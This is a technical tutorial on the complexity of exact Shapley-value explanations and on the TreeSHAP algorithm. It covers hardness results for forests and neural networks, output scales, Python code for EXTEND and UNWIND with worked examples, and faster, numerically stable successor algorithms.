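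### Limits on approximation

Arenas and colleagues proved that when exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, estimating them to within, say, 10% of the true value can be infeasible too.

Their result concerns formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which list alternatives and are true if at least one alternative holds. Counting the satisfying inputs of a DNF formula is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can quickly estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. For Shapley values, no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can guarantee a relative error below 100%, unless NP = RP. (RP contains the yes/no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes".)

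The proof adds a new feature, z, to a formula, so that the new formula is true whenever the original formula or z is true. It then explains an input where z is true. If the original formula is true for every input, z never changes the output and its Shapley value is zero. Otherwise its value is positive. An estimate within 50% of the truth must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing one would determine whether the original formula is always true, and deciding that is a hard problem.

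The result holds even for simple formulas such as "(a and b) or (b and c)", with at most two features in each alternative and no negations. They also proved that, under similar assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can reliably tell which of two features has the larger Shapley value for DNF formulas without negations.

These theorems matter less in practice than they might seem to, because they concern relative error. Sampling can still estimate a yes/no classifier's Shapley value to within ±0.01. That is too coarse to distinguish zero from a billionth, but few people reading an explanation need to. The result about comparing features is a better reason for caution, because people often use Shapley values to rank features, and nearly tied features may be impossible to order reliably.

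### The lookup table

Real features are rarely independent. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the feasibility of exact computation depends on the game and the data distribution. The distributions it covers are independent features, the rows of a dataset, and hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates the features one at a time, with probabilities that depend on a hidden state that changes from step to step. It is the most general of the three because it can represent both independent features and any finite dataset.

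This table summarises their results for a single prediction, with one gap filled from Van den Broeck and colleagues:

| Model | Game | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sum of trees, linear regression | baseline, interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, sum of trees, linear regression | conditional | polynomial | hard | hard |
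| Majority vote of trees | all three | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | all three | hard | hard | hard |

For a single prediction, the baseline game uses a reference input instead of a distribution, so its entry is the same in every column. Exact computation is also hard for recurrent neural networks with ReLU units in every combination that Marzouk and colleagues settled.

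The first two rows are the most useful for someone with a tree model. Interventional values are easy to compute under any of these three distributions, even when features are correlated, while conditional values become hard as soon as features are dependent. For the polynomial cases in the first row, a feature's average Shapley value over the whole distribution can also be computed in polynomial time. The proofs assume features with finitely many values, but Marzouk and colleagues note that the results for trees carry over to continuous features.

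The baseline game is hard for neural networks because it is hard to find out whether a feature ever matters. In a committee whose members have different numbers of votes, deciding whether a given member's votes can ever change the outcome is a known hard problem. A neural network can imitate the committee, with each member as a feature, and a feature's Shapley value then shows whether that member can ever change the outcome. The counting identity doesn't explain this hardness, because computing the value of the empty coalition in the baseline game takes just one model run.

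### Why a sum of trees is easy and a vote is hard

A random forest can average the numbers in its trees' leaves, or it can let each tree vote for a class and report the winner. Shapley values are easy to compute for the average but not for the winning class, even if the trees are the same.

When an ensemble sums or averages its trees' outputs, linearity lets us compute each tree's Shapley values separately, then add or average them. A vote applies a threshold to the sum, so the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each tree. To know whether adding a feature to a coalition changes the outcome, we need to know what all the other trees output for the same coalition.

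Marzouk and colleagues show that this threshold can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any input satisfies a list of clauses, each with up to three conditions. For m clauses, they add one feature, the switch, and build a small tree for each clause that votes 1 if the clause is true and the switch is on, and 0 otherwise. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. With 2m − 1 trees in total, a majority for 1 needs m votes, so all m clause trees must vote 1.

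The input to be explained has every feature on, and the baseline has every feature off. Each coalition of the original features turns its members on and leaves the rest off, so it corresponds to one truth assignment for the clauses. Adding the switch changes the vote only if that assignment satisfies every clause. The switch therefore has a positive Shapley value exactly when the clauses have a solution.

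With two clauses, "A or B" and "not A or not B", the solutions are A alone and B alone. In the vote, the switch adds 1 to those two coalitions and 0 to the others. With three features in total, each of these coalitions has weight 1/6, so the switch's value is 1/3. If the forest added its trees' outputs instead, the switch would get 2/3 from each clause tree, or 4/3 in total. Each 2/3 depends on only one clause, so you can't tell from the total whether any input satisfies both.

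Limiting the number of trees helps, but limiting their depth doesn't, because each clause tree here already uses at most four features. A vote of three trees with 16 leaves each has at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, and we can treat each combination as one leaf of a larger tree. With 100 trees there would be up to 16^100 combinations.

In practice, the simplest solution is to explain the quantity the model computes before applying the threshold. For example, the share of a forest's trees that voted for a class is an average of trees, so it is easy to explain, unlike the winning class.

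### Choosing the output scale

Classifiers usually have several outputs that carry the same information. A logistic regression, for example, can give log-odds, odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") or a probability. These are easy to convert into one another, but their Shapley values differ in size and in how hard they are to compute.

The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so each feature's interventional value is β(x − μ). The odds are the exponential of a sum, which is a product with one factor per feature. Mohammadi and colleagues compute exact interventional values for such products, using a method similar to the one the first section applied to a single leaf. The same approach covers the odds of a naive Bayes classifier and the relative risk in a Cox survival model. The probability can't be written as a sum or product of one term per feature,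 and computing its Shapley values is #P-hard in general.

The choice also affects the explanation. Suppose a logistic regression has log-odds −3 + 2 × Cough + 3 × Fever, and we explain a person with both symptoms against a baseline with neither:

| Output | Baseline | Prediction | Cough's value | Fever's value | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Odds | 0.05 | 7.39 | 3.35 | 3.99 | 46% |
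| Probability | 0.047 | 0.881 | 0.301 | 0.532 | 36% |

One row's Shapley values can't be converted into another's, so it would be a mistake to compute log-odds values and present them as percentage points of probability. With two features, all three rows can be computed by enumeration. The scale limits feasibility only when there are too many features for enumeration.

The same applies to boosted classifiers, whose tree outputs add up to the log-odds. If the leaf values are large, the logistic curve that turns the log-odds into a probability is close to a threshold, and the 3-SAT construction above works almost unchanged. Most readers find probabilities easier to understand than log-odds, so a reasonable compromise is to give exact Shapley values for the log-odds and state the predicted probability next to them.

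### Why TreeSHAP can't be repaired

TreeSHAP's path-dependent values differ from conditional ones, and the algorithm probably can't be modified to return exact conditional values for the training data in polynomial time. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute these values unless the counting problems in #P can also be solved in polynomial time.

For a single coalition S, v(S) is easy to compute by averaging the model's outputs over the rows that agree with x on the features in S. But each coalition selects its own set of rows, and summing over all the coalitions is equivalent to a weighted version of a counting problem. The problem is to count the ways to keep some rows and some features so that no kept row disagrees with x on a kept feature, and it is #P-hard. The interventional game avoids it by using every background row for every coalition,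 which lets us handle the rows one at a time.

Only a simpler data distribution would make the conditional game easier to compute, because the model plays almost no part in this difficulty. The problem is #P-hard even if the model just returns the value of one feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that conditional values are also hard to compute under naive Bayes distributions, where the features are independent once the value of one common variable is known, even for a model that just returns that variable.

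The argument extends to trees because a dataset of yes/no features can be turned into a tree that tests the features in a fixed order and gives each distinct row its own path, ending in a leaf that records how often the row occurs. The tree is at most about twice the size of the dataset. An algorithm that could compute exact conditional values from any such tree would therefore solve the problem for any dataset.

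TreeSHAP avoids the problem because it uses the covers recorded at each split and never looks for the rows that match a coalition.

### The assumptions behind "hard"

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is impossible to solve in polynomial time. The hardness results for exact values rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm for finding one. The #P-hardness results need only the slightly weaker assumption that the counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which would follow from P ≠ NP. The result on relative error needs the stronger assumption that NP ≠ RP. Most computer scientists believe all three assumptions, but P versus NP was still open in late 2026.

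A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*) with a machine-checked proof (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). We can therefore no longer infer that a problem as hard as 3-SAT must take exponential time. None of the theorems in this section depends on the hypothesis. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm for Shapley values would give polynomial-time algorithms for other problems, but not how slow the best algorithm must be.

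### If the answer is "hard"

A hardness theorem describes the worst case in a class of models, and a particular model may be much easier. With up to about 20 features, we can still enumerate all coalitions for any game whose coalition values we can compute.

If there are more, it may be possible to change one of the four choices. Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities makes exact computation easy for a boosted classifier, and explaining vote shares does the same for a voting forest. Replacing the conditional game with the interventional one also works for trees, but it changes the question, so it only makes sense if the interventional game suits the purpose.

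Neural networks offer fewer options. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied what makes exact computation hard for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Interventional Shapley values remain hard to compute even if the number of layers is fixed, but they can be computed in polynomial time if the width of the layers is bounded. Exact computation can therefore be feasible for a deep, narrow binarized network but not for a shallow, wide one. Most networks in practical use are wide and not binarized, so the polynomial-time result doesn't cover them.

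## Running the original TreeSHAP recursion

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a sum of trees under the path-dependent game without enumerating coalitions. Lundberg and Lee published the first version in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), and they and their colleagues refined it in papers up to 2020. These papers describe v(S) as a conditional expectation, but the algorithm computes the path-dependent game.

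### One coalition at a time

The slow method applies the walking rule directly. Lundberg and colleagues call it EXPVALUE. In Python, with `hot_child(node, x)` standing for the child that the input x goes to:

```python
def expvalue(node, x, S):
    if node.is_leaf:
        return node.value
    if node.feature in S:
        return expvalue(hot_child(node, x), x, S)
    left, right = node.left, node.right
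    return (left.cover * expvalue(left, x, S)
            + right.cover * expvalue(right, x, S)) / node.cover
```

For Model B with only Fever present, the function returns 45, as before.

Calling this function for every coalition and putting the results into the subset formula gives the exact Shapley values, so this method is a good test for faster code. Lundberg and colleagues checked their open-source implementation against it on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

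### All coalitions at once

Evaluating each coalition separately repeats much of the same work. At the root of Model B, every coalition containing Cough goes entirely to the "yes" child, and every other coalition sends half its weight to each child. Fever's presence in the coalition doesn't matter at this split. We can therefore push all the coalitions down the tree together, as long as we record enough about them to compute the Shapley values at the leaves.

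Suppose each coalition starts at the root with a weight of 1. By the time it reaches a leaf, its weight is a product with one factor per feature on the path. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, writes v(S) as the sum over leaves of this weight times the leaf's value. At the leaf holding 90, the four coalitions arrive with these weights:

- no features: 1/4
- Cough: 1/2
- Fever: 1/2
- Cough and Fever: 1

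TreeSHAP adds them separately for each coalition size, which here gives 1/4, 1 and 1, because the Shapley formula gives coalitions of different sizes different weights. Those weights couldn't be applied to a single total of 2.25. A path with 10 different features has 1,024 coalitions but only 11 sizes, so it needs 11 sums.

The algorithm stores these sums already multiplied by a Shapley weight. If the path so far contains k different features, the entry for size s is

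$$w[s] = \frac{s!\,(k-s)!}{(k+1)!} \times (\text{total weight of the coalitions of size } s).$$

The fraction is the Shapley weight for a feature joining a coalition of size s in a game with k + 1 features. At a leaf, we take out the feature whose share we want and treat it as the joining feature. Features that don't appear on the path are null players in the leaf's game, so the formula can ignore them.

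Besides w, the record holds three things for each feature on the path:

- the feature's index
- its zero fraction z, the share of a coalition's weight that follows this path when the feature is missing
- its one fraction o, which is 1 if x passes all the path's tests on this feature and 0 otherwise

The published listings put all four items in one list. Because w has one more entry than there are features, that list begins with a dummy entry that corresponds to no feature. The code below avoids the dummy by storing w separately.

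### Adding a feature with EXTEND

When the path reaches a new feature with fractions z and o, EXTEND updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}[s] = z\,\frac{k+1-s}{k+2}\,w[s] + o\,\frac{s}{k+2}\,w[s-1].$$

A coalition that excludes the new feature stays the same size and gains a factor of z, while one that includes it grows by one and gains a factor of o.

The fractions arise because the Shapley value is an average over orders. Put the k features and the feature we will eventually credit in a random order, and suppose s of the k come before the credited one. A new feature can go into any of k + 2 positions, of which s + 1 are before the credited feature and k + 1 − s are after it. So the new feature is present with probability (s + 1)/(k + 2), which moves weight from size s to size s + 1, and it is missing otherwise.

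### Removing a feature with UNWIND

At a leaf with d features on its path, computing feature i's share requires the weights of the other d − 1 features. Building these from scratch would take d − 1 calls to EXTEND for each feature. UNWIND computes them in one pass by reversing a single EXTEND call.

Because w depends on sums over coalitions, adding the same features in a different order gives the same result. We can therefore remove any feature as though it had been the last one added. Let w now be the weights that include the feature, and let k be the number of features left after removing it. The largest size, k + 1, can only come from a coalition of size k that gained the feature, so

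$$w[k+1] = o\,\frac{k+1}{k+2}\,w_{\text{old}}[k].$$

This gives the old weight for size k. Subtracting its contribution from w[k] leaves an equation for the old weight for size k − 1, and so on down to size 0.

If o is 0, no coalition containing the feature reaches this leaf, so each equation contains only one old weight. That weight is the current one times (k + 2)/(z(k + 1 − s)).

### The whole algorithm

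```python
def extend(w, z, o):
    k = len(w) - 1                  # features before this one
    new = [0.0] * (k + 2)
    for s in range(k + 1):
        new[s]     += z * w[s] * (k + 1 - s) / (k + 2)
        new[s + 1] += o * w[s] * (s + 1) / (k + 2)
    return new

def unwind(w, z, o):
    k = len(w) - 2                  # features left afterwards
    old = [0.0] * (k + 1)
    if o == 0:
        for s in range(k + 1):
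            old[s] = w[s] * (k + 2) / (z * (k + 1 - s))
    else:
        rest = w[k + 1]
        for s in range(k, -1, -1):
            old[s] = rest * (k + 2) / (o * (s + 1))
            rest = w[s] - z * old[s] * (k + 1 - s) / (k + 2)
    return old

def tree_shap(root, x, M):
    phi = [0.0] * M

    def recurse(node, path, w):     # path maps feature -> (z, o)
        if node.is_leaf:
            for i, (z, o) in path.items():
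                phi[i] += sum(unwind(w, z, o)) * (o - z) * node.value
            return
        j, z_in, o_in = node.feature, 1.0, 1.0
        if j in path:               # an earlier split used feature j
            z_in, o_in = path[j]
            w = unwind(w, z_in, o_in)
        hot = hot_child(node, x)
        for child in (node.left, node.right):
            z = z_in * child.cover / node.cover
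            o = o_in if child is hot else 0.0
            if z > 0 or o > 0:
                recurse(child, {**path, j: (z, o)}, extend(w, z, o))

    recurse(root, {}, [1.0])
    return phi
```

At a leaf, the sum of the unwound weights is the average weight of the coalitions that feature i might join. Adding the feature changes its factor from z to o, so the leaf contributes that average times (o − z) times the leaf's value to the feature's Shapley value.

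Each recursive call gets its own copy of the path and the weights, so that changes made in one branch don't affect the other. The test before the recursive call skips a branch if both fractions are zero, because such a branch contributes nothing and would make UNWIND divide by zero.

`hot_child` has to follow the split rule of the library that trained the model, or inputs that fall exactly on a threshold get the explanation for a different leaf. The published listing sends an input left if its value is less than or equal to the threshold, while the sample implementation in SHAP's documentation does so only if the value is strictly smaller. `hot_child` also has to handle missing values, which some libraries send down a default branch. SHAP's sample code treats that branch as the one x takes. A feature with a missing value still counts as present if it is in the coalition.

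For an ensemble, we run `tree_shap` on every tree and add the results, and for a random forest we then divide by the number of trees. The function returns only the features' Shapley values, so a complete explanation also needs v(∅), the average leaf value weighted by cover.

Some of the published listings contain errors. In the 2019 preprint by Lundberg and colleagues, EXTEND divides by l, the length of the list before the new entry, instead of l + 1. On Model B this gives Cough and Fever 33.75 each, a total of 67.5 instead of 65. Their 2018 listing also miscounts the length. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reprints the algorithm from the 2020 journal article with the right fractions, but UNWIND in that listing drops the last entry of the list before reading from it, so a literal transcription can fail when it removes the newest feature. SHAP's sample code reads the fractions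 first.

### The Cough and Fever tree, step by step

The person has both symptoms, and every split in Model B divides its rows evenly, so every zero fraction is 1/2. Going down the tree, EXTEND produces these weights:

| Position in the tree | Feature added | z | o | w[0] | w[1] | w[2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | – | – | 1 | | |
| Cough yes | Cough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| Cough yes, Fever yes (leaf 90) | Fever | 1/2 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
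| Cough yes, Fever no (leaf 10) | Fever | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Cough no | Cough | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | |
| Cough no, Fever yes (leaf 0) | Fever | 1/2 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Cough no, Fever no (leaf 0) | Fever | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

For the third row, EXTEND starts from 1/4 and 1/2 with k = 1:

- w[0] = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- w[1] = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6
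- w[2] = 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

These agree with the earlier sums. The subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 had totals of 1/4, 1 and 1, and their Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3.

To find Cough's share of the leaf holding 90, UNWIND starts from the largest size. The old weight for size 1 is 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2. Its contribution to w[1] is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which leaves 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. The old weight for size 0 is 1/12 × 3 = 1/4. These two weights, which are those for a path containing only Fever, sum to 3/4, so Cough's share is 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 90 = 33.75.

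At the leaf holding 10, Fever's one fraction is 0, so removing Fever uses the separate equations, which give 1/12 × 3/(1/2 × 2) = 1/4 for size 0 and 1/12 × 3/(1/2 × 1) = 1/2 for size 1. The sum is again 3/4, and Fever's share is 3/4 × (0 − 1/2) × 10 = −3.75.

The full set of removals is:

| Leaf | Weights without Cough | Sum | Cough's share | Weights without Fever | Sum | Fever's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
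| Yes, yes (90) | 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 | 33.75 | 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 | 33.75 |
| Yes, no (10) | 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 | −3.75 |
| No, yes (0) | 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| No, no (0) | 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 35 | | | 30 |

A tree of the same shape with different leaf values has the same weights, so it is a convenient test for new code. One of SHAP's tutorials has such a tree, with 2 in the first leaf, 1 in the second and 0 in the others. For an input with both features on, the tutorial lists Shapley values of 0.875 for the root feature and 0.375 for the other. The weights in the table give the same results, 3/4 × 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.875 and 3/4 × 1/2 × 2 − 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.375.

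### When a path tests the same feature twice

Trees often split on the same feature more than once. Suppose a tree first tests whether a person's temperature is above 38°C, then whether they have a cough, and then whether their temperature is above 39°C. Of 100 training rows, 40 pass the first test, 20 of those have a cough, and 5 of those 20 pass the last test. We want to explain the tree's prediction for a person with a cough and a temperature of 38.5°C.

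Temperature is either in a coalition or not. If the record had two entries for temperature, the algorithm would count impossible coalitions in which it is known at the first split and missing at the last. The algorithm would also count it twice in the coalition's size.

The recursion avoids this by removing the earlier entry before adding the new one. Just before the last split, the record has temperature with fractions (0.4, 1) and cough with fractions (0.5, 1), and the weights are 1/15, 3/20 and 1/3. Removing temperature leaves 1/4 and 1/2, the weights for cough alone. The algorithm then adds temperature back with combined fractions:

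- For the child at or below 39°C, z = 0.4 × 15/20 = 0.3 and o = 1, which gives the weights 1/20, 2/15 and 1/3.
- For the child above 39°C, z = 0.4 × 5/20 = 0.1 and o = 0, which gives 1/60, 1/60 and 0.

The recursion also multiplies a feature's one fractions, so once the input fails a test on that feature, o stays 0 for the rest of the path, even if the input would pass a later test on the same feature.

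In their version for graphics processors, Mitchell and colleagues instead combine a path's tests on each feature into a single range of allowed values, such as 38 to 39°C, before starting. They also multiply the tests' cover shares, so the descent never has to remove an entry.

### What it costs

EXTEND and UNWIND each make one pass over w, which has at most D + 1 entries for a tree of depth D. An internal node requires one or two calls to EXTEND and at most one to UNWIND, so it takes time proportional to D. A leaf requires one call to UNWIND for each feature on its path, which is up to D calls of about D steps each, or about D² steps. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes, so the leaves take most of the time. The total running time is proportional to LD² for one tree and TLD² for T trees.

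The number of features M doesn't appear in this bound, so adding columns that the trees never use barely changes the running time. Repeated splits on the same feature also add little work, because the record holds only distinct features. For example, w never has more than six entries in a deep tree that splits on only five features. Memory use is proportional to D² + M, because the recursion keeps one copy of the record for each level above the current node, plus the output.

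EXPVALUE, by comparison, may visit every node for each of the 2^M coalitions, which takes time proportional to TL2^M. The 2019 preprint gives TLM2^M for the slow method, which is the time needed to recompute the coalition values for each feature instead of storing them.

For 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features, TLD² is about 10^8 steps if every tree is full, with 1,024 leaves. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported a time of 0.08 seconds for such a model, or roughly 1.3 billion steps a second. At that speed, the slow method would need about 1.3 × 10^36 steps and take around 3 × 10^19 years.

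Large jobs can still be slow. Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, reported that explaining 20 million rows with a random forest of 400 trees and maximum depth 12 could take 15 hours on a server with 100 cores. If the trees were full, each core ran just under a billion steps per second, close to the 2018 speed. Later algorithms take fewer steps and reduce the rounding error that UNWIND's divisions can cause.

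Speed also depends on the programming language. In SHAP's documentation, XGBoost's compiled version of TreeSHAP took 0.47 seconds to explain 1,000 rows of housing data with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The sample Python code took 18.9 seconds on a random forest with the same number of trees and depth limit, even with a compiler for numerical Python. A hand-written version is useful for learning the algorithm or testing another implementation, but it is too slow for explaining a large dataset.

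### The cheaper method that uses one order

Saabas's heuristic follows x's path down each tree only once, crediting each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. For Model B, it gives 25 to Cough and 40 to Fever, which are their marginal contributions when Cough is added before Fever.

TreeSHAP averages both orders, while Saabas's method uses only the order of the splits. Comparing Models A and B shows how that makes it inconsistent:

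| Model | Root feature | Cough's contribution if first | Cough's contribution if second | Shapley value | Saabas value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fever | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| B | Cough | 25 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

In either order, cough contributes 5 points more in Model B than in Model A. Its Saabas value is still 15 points lower in Model B, because the heuristic uses the "second" column for Model A and the "first" column for Model B.

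The bias gets worse with depth. For example, suppose a tree returns 1 if ten independent yes/no features are all "yes" and 0 otherwise, and each feature is "yes" half the time. For an input with ten "yes" answers, each feature has a Shapley value of about 0.1 because the features play identical roles, but Saabas's method gives the root feature about 0.001 and the last feature on the path 0.5. Training algorithms choose the most useful split first, so the feature that gets almost no credit is often the most important one. Lundberg and colleagues make this point about trees that compute AND functions like this one.

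Lundberg and colleagues proved that for yes/no features, Saabas values converge to Shapley values as the number of trees grows, if the trees are fully grown and split completely at random. Every order of the features then appears equally often on x's path, so averaging over trees is equivalent to averaging over orders. Ordinary random forests and boosted trees don't meet this condition because they are split to fit the data.

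The difference also shows up in trained models. Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted model with 50 trees to score the sentiment of airline tweets. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the word feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the value from another random tweet. If the attribution was right, the score should rise. The total rise was larger when they chose the word by its Shapley value than when they used Saabas values or any of three global importance measures. The test checks only the top negative word in each tweet, which a reader of an explanation is likely to look at first.

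SHAP still offers Saabas's method through the option `approximate=True`, with a warning that it gives too much weight to lower splits. Anyone given a table of SHAP values should ask whether this option was on. Saabas values also sum to the prediction minus the average output, so checking the total can't distinguish them from exact Shapley values.

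## Computing the same values faster and without rounding failure

TreeSHAP does most of its computation at the leaves, where UNWIND removes the path's features one at a time. On deep trees this is slow and can lose so much precision that the output is wrong. Newer algorithms compute the same path-dependent values with less work, and the most recent ones also avoid this loss. XGBoost switched to one of them in June 2026.

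### A leaf is a product

In the last section, a coalition's weight at a leaf was the product of the one fractions o for the path's present features and the zero fractions z for its missing ones. For the empty coalition, this product is the share of training rows that reached the leaf. Let r be this share times the leaf's value.

Adding feature j to a coalition replaces z_j with o_j, which multiplies the weight by q_j = o_j/z_j. The leaf's game is therefore

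$$v(S) = r\prod_{j\in S} q_j.$$

The multiplier q_j is 1/z_j if x passes all the path's tests on feature j, and 0 otherwise. For the person with both symptoms, Model B's two non-zero leaves have these numbers:

| Leaf | r | q for Cough | q for Fever | v(none) | v(Cough) | v(Fever) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes (90) | 22.5 | 2 | 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Yes, no (10) | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

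Adding feature i changes v(S) to q_i v(S), so its marginal contribution is (q_i − 1)v(S). Its Shapley value for the leaf is therefore q_i − 1 times the Shapley-weighted average of v(S) over coalitions S of the other features. If the path never tests feature i, then q_i = 1 and its Shapley value for the leaf is zero.

The algorithms below differ mainly in how they compute that average.

### One polynomial per subtree

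Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, turned the average into polynomial arithmetic. For a path with d distinct features, multiply out

$$G(y) = r\prod_{j=1}^{d}(1 + q_j y).$$

As with the leaf polynomial in the first section, the coefficient of y^s is the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size s. Dividing G by (1 + q_i y) removes feature i. If the remaining coefficients are a_0, …, a_{d−1}, feature i's share is

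$$(q_i - 1)\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\frac{a_s}{d\binom{d-1}{s}}.$$

The fractions are the Shapley weights for a game with d players. Yu and colleagues write the factors as q_j + y, which reverses the order of the coefficients but gives the same result because the Shapley weights are symmetric. For Cough at the leaf holding 90, the remaining polynomial is 22.5 + 45y, and both weights are 1/2, so the share is 33.75.

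So far this is TreeSHAP in different notation. We save work by adding polynomials before applying the weights. Both leaves on the coughing side of Model B have the same multiplier for Cough. After we remove Cough, their polynomials are 22.5 + 45y and 2.5, which sum to 25 + 45y. Applying the weights once gives (25 + 45)/2 = 35, Cough's whole Shapley value. In a larger tree, one calculation at the top of a subtree replaces a separate calculation for each leaf below it.

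Leaves in the same subtree can have different numbers of features on their paths, and so different Shapley weights. Multiplying the shorter path's polynomial by (1 + y) fixes this by adding a null player, a feature with a multiplier of 1. For the leaf holding 90, (22.5 + 45y)(1 + y) = 22.5 + 67.5y + 45y². The weights for three players are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the result is again 33.75.

The second complication is a path that tests a feature twice. In the temperature example from the last section, the first split gives temperature a multiplier of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the later split changes it to 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 for people at or below 39°C. The algorithm works up the tree, so it reaches the later split first, where it adds the share calculated with 3.33 and subtracts the share calculated with 2.5. At the first split, it adds the share calculated with 2.5 for everything below, which cancels the subtraction.

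The algorithm performs a fixed number of polynomial operations at each of the tree's 2L − 1 nodes. Most of these operations take time proportional to D, but multiplying by a power of (1 + y) takes longer if the program stores coefficients. Yu and colleagues therefore store each polynomial as its values at D + 1 fixed points. The program can then add, multiply or divide polynomials by doing the same to their values at each point. The total time is proportional to LD, compared with LD² for TreeSHAP, and memory use is still proportional to D² + M.

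On one processor core, the algorithm ran faster than TreeSHAP in every setting tested, across two datasets and tree depths from 2 to 18.

### Where the digits go

The Shapley weights apply to a polynomial's coefficients, but Linear TreeSHAP stores the polynomial's values at chosen points. A Vandermonde matrix, whose row for the point y is 1, y, y², y³ and so on, turns the coefficients into these values. To weight the coefficients, the program needs the inverse of this matrix, which it can compute once in advance.

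The inverse magnifies errors because different high powers can be nearly equal. The program's points lie between −1 and 1, where y^18 and y^20 never differ by more than 0.04, so small errors in the values can cause large errors in the coefficients. A matrix's condition number measures how much it can magnify relative errors. According to Li and colleagues, this number grows exponentially with depth for any choice of real points, and for Linear TreeSHAP it already exceeds 100,000 at depth 20.

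They also tried points spaced evenly around the complex unit circle, for which the matrix has a condition number of 1. This helped, but the error of TreeProb, their algorithm built on this matrix, still grew from about 10^−8 with 35 points to about 10 with 65.

TreeSHAP doesn't use a Vandermonde matrix, but its UNWIND step can also amplify rounding errors. UNWIND works down from the largest coalition size, and each step subtracts a multiple of the weight found in the step before. If k features remain after the removal and x passes the removed feature's tests, an error in the weight for size s causes an error z(k + 1 − s)/s times as large in the weight for size s − 1. In the lower half of the sizes, (k + 1 − s)/s is above 1.

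The worst case is a path that almost all the training rows followed at every split, so that the zero fractions are close to 1 and the weights are all of similar size. With 30 features remaining, an error made at size 15 can then grow by a factor of

$$\binom{30}{15} \approx 155 \text{ million}$$

by the time the calculation reaches size 0. Double-precision numbers have about 16 digits, so about eight would survive. Single-precision numbers have about seven, so none would.

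Adam Karczmarz and colleagues (2022) published another algorithm that takes time proportional to LD. It avoids the Vandermonde matrix but has to reverse the same kind of step, and Li and colleagues found that the condition number of that step also grows exponentially with depth.

### Averaging over a probability

Shapley values can be computed without the coefficients or UNWIND. Suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so feature i's average marginal contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest.

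Let B_i(p) be feature i's expected marginal contribution when each other feature is present with probability p. This is the weighted Banzhaf value. At p = 1/2, every coalition is equally likely, and it is the ordinary Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. Averaging over all arrival times gives

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_i(p)\,dp.$$

The idea goes back to work by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1972, and it holds for any game. It is useful for trees because a leaf's game is a product. Feature j contributes the factor 1 if missing and q_j if present, so its expected factor is 1 − p + pq_j. The features are present independently, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors:

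$$B_i(p) = r\,(q_i - 1)\prod_{j\neq i}(1 - p + p\,q_j).$$

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most d − 1, because each of the other features contributes one linear factor. Gauss-Legendre quadrature integrates a function by adding up its values at k fixed points, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and it is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1. So k = d/2 points, rounded up, give the exact Shapley value.

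Model B has two features, so one point is enough. It lies at p = 1/2 and has weight 1. For Cough at the leaf holding 90,

$$B(p) = 22.5 \times (2 - 1) \times (1 - p + 2p) = 22.5\,(1 + p),$$

and at p = 1/2 this is 22.5 × 1.5 = 33.75. At the leaf holding 10, the same point gives Cough 2.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.25 and Fever 2.5 × (−1) × 1.5 = −3.75. These are the shares that TreeSHAP found with its removals.

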